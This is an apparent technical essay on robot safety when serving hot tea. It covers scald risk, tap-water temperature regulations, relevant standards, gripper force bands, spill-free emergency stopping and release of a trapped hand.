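The simplest way to cool a drink is to wait. Abraham and Diller estimate that an open cup loses 10 to 15 degrees in five minutes and that a lid roughly doubles the time needed. But the wait depends on the cup and on who might be burned. In *Review of the initial treatment and avoidance of scald injuries*, Bourdon, Nelson-Cheeseman and Abraham (2017) calculate that a drink served at 95 °C in an uncovered 473-millilitre cup can burn an adult to the middle of the dermis for the first 6 minutes and a child for the first 9. *How would you like your tea, vicar?* found the potential for a full-thickness burn even after ten minutes of cooling or with cold milk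 added. A robot should therefore measure the temperature instead of relying on a timer.

The robot could also add cool water to the tea. To make 200 millilitres at 60 °C from tea at 85 °C and water at 20 °C, it needs about 123 millilitres of tea and 77 of water. The tea will be weak unless the robot brews it stronger or uses cooled tea instead of water.

### Fifty millilitres too much

If the robot overfills the cup by 50 millilitres and all of the excess lands on a cotton-covered lap, the spill could soak 625 square centimetres of cloth, about the size of a sheet of A4 paper. This estimate uses Log's figures, which imply that one square centimetre of the cloth holds about 0.08 millilitres. The soaked area would be about 3 to 4 per cent of an adult's skin and perhaps 10 per cent of a small child's, if the child's lap were that large. Some of the tea would run off, so the soaked area would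 be smaller.

The spill covers the same area at 85 °C and at 60 °C. Relative to skin at 37 °C, it carries about 10 kilojoules of heat at 85 °C and about 4.8 at 60 °C. If burns depended only on the heat available, the cooler tea would be roughly half as dangerous.

The temperature at the skin shows a much larger difference. When two materials touch, the surface between them settles at

T_contact = (e_c × T_c + e_s × T_s) / (e_c + e_s)

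where T_c and T_s are the starting temperatures of the wet cloth and the skin. Each e is the square root of that material's thermal conductivity times its density times its specific heat. With Log's values, the skin warms slightly more than half of the way to the temperature of the cloth. After the dry cotton has cooled the tea a little, the cloth starts at about 81 °C for the hotter spill and 58 °C for the cooler one. The skin then reaches about 60 °C in the first case and 48 °C in the second.

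The damage integral predicts that cells die about 5,000 times as fast at 60 °C as at 48 °C. The 85 °C spill gives Log's Ω of 0.97, close to the threshold for a burn through the epidermis. At 48 °C, even 30 seconds of contact adds less than 0.01. If the constants were wrong by a factor of five, the total would still be about 0.03.

This result applies only to a thin layer of tea that cools quickly. If the same 50 millilitres collect in a fold of clothing with an area of 25 square centimetres, they stand 2 centimetres deep and stay hot for much longer. The skin is then closer to being in a bath at 60 °C, where the usual figure for a scald is 3 to 5 seconds.

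### Four bounds on an overpour

A designer can limit the harm from a bad pour by restricting the tea's temperature, the vessel's size, the spout's width or where the robot pours. The table shows how well each restriction works against four errors.

| Bound | "A bit" taken as far too much | "More" several times over | "Hotter" taken as far too hot | The stream misses the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
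| Lower liquid temperature | Shallower burn | Shallower burn | Works only if no request can raise the limit | Shallower burn |
| Source vessel no larger than the cup's free space | No overflow | Works only if each refill depends on the space left | No protection | Smaller burn |
| Capped flow rate | More time to react | More time to react | No protection | More time to react |
| Pouring place away from the body | Spill lands elsewhere | Spill lands elsewhere | Protects only during the pour | Spill lands elsewhere |

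A temperature limit covers the widest range of accidents, including a misread volume, a dropped cup and tea that slops out when the robot brakes. Of the four limits, it also lowers the risk most once somebody is holding the cup. Repeated requests for "hotter" tea add up, as they do with force, and four requests at 5 degrees each take the tea from 60 to 80 °C. The limit therefore belongs in a thermostat or a valve that the language software can't adjust. It will prevent people who like their tea at 70 °C from having it that hot.

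With the small vessel, the robot doesn't have to stop pouring in time. A jug that holds 60 millilitres can't put more than 60 into the cup, even if the software keeps it upside down. But the space left in the cup changes, so the robot has to check the level before each refill, with a sensor that doesn't depend on the person's words. A 250-millilitre cup with 150 millilitres in it has room for one jugful, but a second would overflow it by 20. If the robot misses the cup, a full jug can still soak 750 square centimetres of cotton, though a litre pot could soak a far larger area.

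A narrow spout limits the flow rate whatever the tilt. For a hole in the side of a vessel, the flow is approximately

r = 0.6 × a × √(2 × g × h)

where a is the area of the hole, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of the liquid above it. With 10 centimetres of tea above the hole, a diameter of 2.5 millimetres gives about 4 millilitres a second. At that rate, an overpour of 50 millilitres takes more than 12 seconds, compared with less than 2 seconds at 30 millilitres a second. Somebody who is watching has time to stop it or move the cup, but if nobody is, a slow stream fills a lap as surely as a fast one. It may even burn more deeply, because fresh hot tea keeps arriving and stops the wet cloth from cooling. For a person who can't move away, this is a poor bound on its own.

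Pouring at a counter away from the person, over a tray large enough to hold everything in the pot, protects them from any mistake about volume. They need not be far away to avoid liquid that runs off the edge, since tea leaving a 75-centimetre counter at half a metre per second lands about 20 centimetres out. But the robot still has to carry the cup to the table, and if it misread "a bit more", the cup may be full to the brim. It would need to check the level before leaving the counter. A toddler standing at the counter would also be at risk unless the robot pours inside an enclosure.

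With these bounds combined, a robot that pours tea at 60 °C from a small jug over a tray could get the volume, timing and aim wrong in the same pour without burning a person sitting across the room.

### What happened when bathrooms got cooler water

Household plumbing offers decades of evidence on temperature limits. *Tap water scald burns in children*, a 1970s study by Feldman, Schaller and colleagues, found bath water at 54 °C or more in 80 per cent of the homes tested. In 45 per cent of the injuries studied, the unsupervised child or another child had turned on the tap.

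A 1983 Washington State law required manufacturers to preset new water heaters to 49 °C. Residents could still turn them up, so the setting was a conservative default. *Tap water burn prevention* (1991) compared homes before and after the law. The average tap temperature fell from 61 °C in 1977 to 50 °C in 1988, and few people had raised the setting. Hospital admissions for tap water burns fell from 5.5 a year in the 1970s to 2.4.

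The law doesn't explain all of the drop. The later period ran from July 1979 to May 1988, so it includes about four years before the law existed. By 1988, 70 per cent of homes with older heaters had water below 54 °C, compared with 84 per cent of those with newer ones, so people had also turned their heaters down for some other reason, perhaps publicity. The count was also small, at 18 patients, and no other state served as a control.

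In a separate survey of 62 families, only 60 per cent had kept the preset temperature, and some families who had not raised it still had water above 54 °C. Shields and colleagues note that researchers had specifically evaluated the preset rule only twice, with mixed results. American manufacturers voluntarily adopted the 49 °C setting in 1988, yet tap water still causes about a quarter of all scald burns in the country, according to BMJ Group.

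Ontario changed its building code in 2004 so that water heaters in new or renovated homes could go no higher than 49 °C. *Incidence of Hot Tap Water Scalds After the Introduction of Regulations* followed 6,952 scald cases in hospital records from 2002 to 2010, including more than two years before the change. Cases treated without admission fell significantly, but the number of hospital admissions, 408 in total, did not change significantly. Most homes kept their old heaters, so a small effect is not surprising. Children and older people, whom a home robot would most need to protect, made up 60 per cent of those admitted.

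A thermostatic mixing valve instead blends hot and cold water just before the tap and holds the mix at a fixed temperature, while the water in the tank stays hot. In Glasgow, researchers randomly assigned 124 families with a child under five, all in social housing, to get a valve set to at most 45 °C or to wait for one. Plumbers fitted the valves behind the bath panel, where families could not easily adjust them. After a year, the typical bath tap ran at 46 °C in homes assigned to a valve and 55 °C in the others.

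The trial measured temperature rather than burns, because scalds are too rare to count in 124 families. The difference is still large, since the table above shows that water at 55 °C can cause a serious burn in under half a minute, while water at 46 °C takes many minutes. About a third of the families who answered said the bath was not hot enough, although most were satisfied. Parents with a valve were also less likely to check the temperature of every bath. Similarly, people who knew that the robot served tea at 60 °C might stop checking their cups and then burn themselves on one that a visitor had poured.

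Australia has applied limits at the tap more widely. Since July 1999, New South Wales has required new installations to deliver water at no more than 50 °C to baths, basins and showers. *Hospitalised hot tap water scald patients following the introduction of regulations* (2010) examined the state's hospital admissions from 1999 to 2007. The hospital paper on water outlets cites a study that found fewer scalds after the rule. Because the admissions records start in the year the rule took effect, they are better evidence of a trend than of its cause.

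Valves can also fail, as 95 per cent of them did in a study that preceded the Glasgow trial. The Australian hospital in the outlet study aimed for 45 °C at the tap and had a separate cut-off at 50 °C, much like the two layers that engineers use for a robot's speed. Even so, staff reported that some outlets seemed too hot. A fixed limit also depends on the person who installs it. *Inquest into the death of Judith Ingham* (Hosking, 2026), a coroner's report from New South Wales, lists among its subjects the requirements for fitting temperature control devices and the oversight of plumbers.

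The household evidence supports valves over adjustable settings mainly because of how valves work. The evidence is good that a device can keep water cooler for a year in ordinary homes, but weaker on how many burns this prevents. The 45 to 50 °C figure doesn't apply to tea, which most people would find too cool at that temperature. A drink at 60 °C leaves much less time to react than a bath at 46 °C, so a robot serving the drink still needs to control where and how much it pours.

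### What the standards cover

ISO 13732-1, the main international standard on contact burns, gives the temperatures at which hot solid surfaces burn skin, for different materials and contact times. Other standards can use these temperatures to set limits for particular products. A designer could use the standard to decide how hot the outside of a teapot or a robot's motor housing may become, but it does not cover splashes of hot liquid. Because a kettle has to boil water to be useful, appliance rules can restrict the temperature of its handle or how easily it tips over, but hardly the temperature of the water it pours.

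The contact tables in ISO/TS 15066 give no maximum temperature or volume for a liquid that a robot carries near people. Such a limit would fit better in ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. A manufacturer would have to check that standard, its coming edition and the national appliance rules before concluding that no limit applies.

Plumbing codes already limit how hot tap water can be. South Australia sets a maximum of 50 °C for water used in washing and a lower one in public buildings meant for children, older people or people with a disability. The New Zealand government's *Prevent scalding from tap water* (2024) states that the country lowered its maximum for most new washing fixtures from 55 to 50 °C in November 2024. A robot standard could similarly set one maximum for tea served at a table and a lower one for tea brought to somebody in bed.

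## When less force, less speed or a stop is the danger

A temperature limit for tea can safely err on the low side, because tea that is too cool doesn't burn anyone, but too little force or speed can be dangerous. A robot that grips a hot mug too lightly drops it. If it supports a patient too weakly, the patient falls, and if it backs away too slowly from a hand it has trapped, it squeezes the hand for longer.

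All four kinds of protection are open to this objection because they usually make the robot do less when the meaning is in doubt. A conservative default uses the lower number, a check between steps pauses the arm, a hard limit cuts the force, and a cautious context model slows the robot. Someone who says "gently" to a robot holding a full mug over her lap may be worse off if the software turns the word into a very small force.

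### How light a grip can be

*Tabero* provides some of the clearest measurements of this problem. It trains a simulated gripper to handle groceries gently by touch. Each fingertip has a soft pad with a grid of markers that shift as an object presses and drags on the pad. The policy sets a target force for each fingertip based on camera images, the instruction and the markers' recent positions.

The researchers trained one policy on gentle examples recorded at a quarter of the normal stiffness and another on examples recorded at a tenth.

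| Stiffness in the gentle examples | Grip for "firmly" | Tasks completed | Grip for "gently" | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 31.3 N | 87% | 8.5 N | 79% |
| A tenth of normal | 32.4 N | 86% | 3.7 N | 52% |

With the first policy, "gently" reduced the grip by 73 per cent and the success rate by 8 percentage points. With the second, it reduced the grip by 89 per cent and the success rate by 34 points. The researchers acknowledge a trade-off between gentleness and reliability at very low forces, and say that their method doesn't optimise for both.

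Recordings made before training suggest that success can drop suddenly as stiffness falls. In one pick-up task, the replayed motion succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts at full stiffness (an average grip of about 35 newtons), 46 at a quarter (about 12 newtons) and 13 at a tenth (about 5 newtons). Another object needed less force, and the robot still succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts with about 7 newtons. The lowest safe grip therefore depends on the object, and a robot can't infer it from the word "gently".

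These are simulations with groceries, and a failed attempt isn't always a dropped object. Grip force explains only part of the failures. With the unfamiliar word "lightly", the second policy gripped about four times as hard as with "gently" but completed only 61 per cent of the tasks.

### Patients who lean on the robot

Safety engineers have long checked for too little as well as too much. In HAZOP, a method that chemical engineers developed in the 1970s, analysts consider what would happen if each quantity in a process were higher or lower than intended. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the method to robots. One of its examples is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps people in elderly care centres stand up, walk and sit down.

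If MIRAS starts to lift a patient with too little battery charge, it may stop partway, and the patient may lose their balance. The analysts thought the patient would most probably fall back onto the seat, but they still rated a fall caused by the robot as severe. They gave the same rating to a robot that fails to enter its safe mode and keeps moving. Their remedy for the battery problem is for the designers to work out the highest possible power consumption and compare it with the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. The robot should start a lift only if it has enough power to lift the patient and later help them sit down.

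MammoBot, a research prototype at the University of York, has two arms that hold up people with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when staff can't do so because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report that the arms need a payload of 8 to 14 kilograms. If most of that is body weight, an arm has to push up with roughly 80 to 140 newtons. A limit of 30 newtons, which may suit wiping someone with a washcloth, would then let the patient sink. The researchers also argue that existing standards on force limits aren't specific enough for such close contact.

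The analysis led to two requirements that may conflict. After a fault or an interruption, the arms must move to a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" before staff step in. But the robot must not release the patient on a single command, since someone might give it too early. A posture with very little force could in effect release her. Its safety depends on how much of her weight the arms still carry and whether her wheelchair supports her until staff reach her. The requirements come from workshops and a model of the procedure, so clinical trials may reveal other problems.

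### Stopping with an open cup

An industrial robot usually makes a safety-rated stop when its controller detects a fault. But if the robot is carrying an open cup of tea, hard braking can throw the tea onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, developed a method at Aalto University for stopping such a robot quickly without a spill. They treat the liquid as a pendulum hanging inside the cup, with the surface always at right angles to the rod. When the cup brakes, the pendulum swings forward and the surface tilts. The slosh angle β is the angle between the rod and the cup's axis. In a round cup of radius R, the liquid rises at the wall by

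height = R × tan β

The gap between the liquid's resting surface and the rim sets the largest slosh angle the robot may allow. The pendulum's length depends on the cup's radius and the liquid's depth.

Once something triggers a stop, a program plans the next two seconds of motion, and it makes a new plan 20 times a second. It looks for the accelerations that stop the cup soonest without exceeding the allowed angle or the arm's own limits. It can tilt the cup as well as slow it down. The robot carries out the start of each plan before the program plans again from the new position. The calculation heavily penalizes exceeding the angle but doesn't rule it out, so the angle isn't a hard limit.

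Hynninen and Kyrki tested a robot arm carrying water in a cylinder with a radius of 40 millimetres. The allowed angle was 5 degrees. They stopped the arm at two points on its path, where it was moving at about 0.49 and 0.42 metres per second. For comparison, they ran the same program without the liquid model.

| Stopping time and largest slosh angle | Water 30 mm deep | Water 60 mm deep | Water 100 mm deep |
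|---|---|---|---|
| First point, with liquid model | 1.02 s, 5.9° | 0.99 s, 5.0° | 0.98 s, 5.3° |
| First point, without it | 0.66 s, 25.1° | 0.72 s, 26.4° | 0.72 s, 21.3° |
| Second point, with liquid model | 0.69 s, 6.2° | 0.68 s, 5.7° | 0.70 s, 5.0° |
| Second point, without it | 0.69 s, 9.6° | 0.70 s, 8.9° | 0.69 s, 8.3° |

At the first point, protecting the water added about 0.3 seconds to the stop. If the braking was roughly steady, the cup travelled about 24 centimetres instead of 17. At the second point, protecting the water added almost no time, probably because the cup was moving mostly downward and braking pressed the water into the cup.

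Hynninen and Kyrki measured the slosh angle from video, not the amount spilled. An angle of 26.4 degrees raises the water by about 20 millimetres at the wall, enough to spill from a cup with 15 millimetres of space below the rim. The comparison method also penalised sudden changes in acceleration, so the table doesn't show what full braking would do.

The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the cup. When the researchers made the pendulum 50 per cent too long, the slosh reached 7.7 degrees. Mugs with complicated shapes are harder to model than cylinders. The program also treats every direction of movement as equally hazardous, so it might steer the cup toward the person while keeping the tea from spilling.

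### How hard a cup can brake

A simple estimate, separate from the Aalto study, shows how much the fill level matters. If an upright cup brakes steadily at a rate *a*, the surface tilts until tan β equals *a*/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The tea reaches the rim when

a = g × H / R

where H is the free space above the resting surface. For a cup with a radius of 40 millimetres and 15 millimetres of free space, this gives

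a = 9.81 × 15 / 40 ≈ 3.7 metres per second squared

Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v² / (2a), so the cup needs about 14 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second. With 30 millimetres of free space, it can be slowed twice as hard and stop in about 7 centimetres.

Real tea sloshes past this steady level. In the frictionless pendulum model, braking that starts suddenly tilts the tea about twice as far as the steady tilt, as long as the swing is small. Allowing for this halves the permitted braking and increases the stopping distances to about 27 and 14 centimetres.

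The longer stop also means the robot must stay farther from people. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needed 89 centimetres plus a margin. Braking at only 1.8 metres per second squared, for the cup with less free space, raises this to about 1.4 metres. If the robot carries the tea at half a metre per second, the distance falls to about 71 centimetres. Carrying the tea slowly, filling the cup less or using a lid lets the robot stop in time without a spill.

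Sometimes a person will still step inside that distance. If the tea is at 60 °C, the robot should probably brake hard even if that spills tea on someone's lap, because a thin spill at that temperature is much less likely to cause a serious burn. A spill of tea straight from a boiled pot may do more harm than a light bump from a slow, padded arm.

### Stopping on a trapped hand

An arm that has trapped a hand may keep pressing on it after the arm stops moving. Suppose the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, and its target is 2 centimetres below the point where the hand stopped the arm. The arm presses with 40 newtons for as long as it holds that target. Locked brakes can also keep the hand compressed, even with the power off.

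*Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of ending such contact. The robot has three jointed legs attached to one platform, and a leg can trap something as it folds. Software estimates the contact force from the robot's motion and motors. When the estimate passes 10 newtons, the platform retreats by up to 5 centimetres along the line of the force. At 40 newtons, the motors switch to only supporting the robot's weight, so that whatever is touching the robot can push it away.

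That passive mode ended collisions sooner than retreating did, but it failed to release a clamped object, which the researchers attribute partly to resistance in the motors. Retreating ended the clamping in less than 110 milliseconds. In collisions at about 0.4 metres per second, the softest setting ended contact after 55 milliseconds and the stiffest after about 100. The planned retreat began from a target position inside the object, so a stiff arm kept pushing while that position moved out.

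Retreat has its own risks. A neural network distinguished clamping from collisions in about 80 per cent of clamping cases, so the robot would sometimes choose the wrong reaction. If that reaction raises the force, the robot falls back on the passive mode, which didn't release the clamped object. These tests also used objects instead of hands. *SafePR* (2025) addresses the risk that the robot may hit itself or reach a pose it can't control well while backing away. It plans a reaction that removes the contact and avoids both problems.

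An arm may also hit someone behind it when it retreats, and one that goes limp may sag onto the hand. If the robot is carrying tea, a fast retreat can cause a spill, but the arm may not need to move far. In the industrial body model, 140 newtons compresses a hand by about 2 millimetres. Backing off by 5 millimetres in a tenth of a second takes an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, which even the cup with 15 millimetres of free space can tolerate. The designer still has to establish which direction frees the hand before relying on such a reflex.

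### A floor as well as a ceiling

The objection shows that the rule "always choose less" is wrong, but it doesn't rule out limits. A designer can decide whether more or less is safer for each quantity in each phase of a task. Where too much and too little both cause harm, the robot needs a minimum and a maximum that no instruction can override.

| Quantity and phase | Harm from too little | Harm from too much | Bounds |
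|---|---|---|---|
| Force while washing an arm | Skin stays dirty | Pain or bruising | Ceiling |
| Speed toward a person | A longer wait | A harder blow | Ceiling |
| Grip on a mug in the air | Dropped mug | Crushed finger or cup | Band |
| Force supporting a patient | A fall | Bruising | Band |
| Braking with an open cup | A collision | A spill | Band |
| Speed away from a trapped hand | A longer squeeze | A spill or a second collision | Band |

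The minimum grip depends on the phase of the task. A mug needs none while it stands on a table, but once the robot lifts it, the robot must maintain a minimum grip until someone else has taken the mug's weight. If dropping the mug is much worse than squeezing it too hard, swapping the penalties in the asymmetric-loss rule makes it pick a high percentile.

Suppose a mug and its tea weigh 0.55 kilograms together, and two gripper fingers hold it by friction alone. If each finger presses with force F, the mug stays put as long as

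2 × c × F ≥ m × (g + a)

Here *c* is the coefficient of friction, *m* is the mass and *a* is the largest upward acceleration. With an assumed *c* of 0.4 and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, each gripper finger needs to apply about 8.1 newtons. A safety factor of 1.5 raises the minimum to about 12 newtons. The maximum is 30 newtons per gripper finger, in case a person's finger gets caught between the gripper and the mug.

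*Tabero*'s second policy used an average total of 3.7 newtons from both fingers for "gently", so each finger pressed with less than 2. At that force the robot in this example would drop the mug, so the floor raises the force to 12 newtons per finger. If the software misreads "firmly" as 80 newtons, the ceiling reduces it to 30. Between 12 and 30 newtons, the force still depends on the person's words.

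If tea has run down the outside and the coefficient of friction falls to 0.15, the floor rises to about 32 newtons. That is above the 30-newton ceiling, so the band is empty. Ordinary code that raises a number to the floor and then cuts it to the ceiling would return 30 newtons without warning. The mug might stay in the gripper, but with less than the intended safety margin. The software therefore has to check for an empty band before it picks a force.

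If the band is empty, the robot should change the task. It could dry the mug, support it from below or carry it on a tray. With 125 millilitres of tea instead of 250, the floor falls to about 25 newtons and the band is no longer empty. The robot could also put the mug on the table and let the person pick it up, which keeps their fingers away from the gripper. If none of these is possible, it should leave the mug where it is and explain why.

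The choice is harder if the mug becomes slippery in mid-air, and letting go is then the wrong emergency response. If nobody's hand is near the gripper, the robot can grip harder than the handover limit allows, up to a separate limit for the mug, and lower the mug to the nearest clear surface. If a finger is caught, the robot may have to support the mug from below before opening the gripper.

A minimum force is also harder to guarantee than a maximum. A controller can reduce an excessive command, but it can't create friction or keep a motor pressing after the power fails. The minimum has to apply to the force the robot delivers, which can be far below what a simulation predicts, as Wu and colleagues found with their real arm. A spring-closed gripper would keep hold of the mug during a power cut, but it would also keep hold of a trapped finger, so it needs a manual release.
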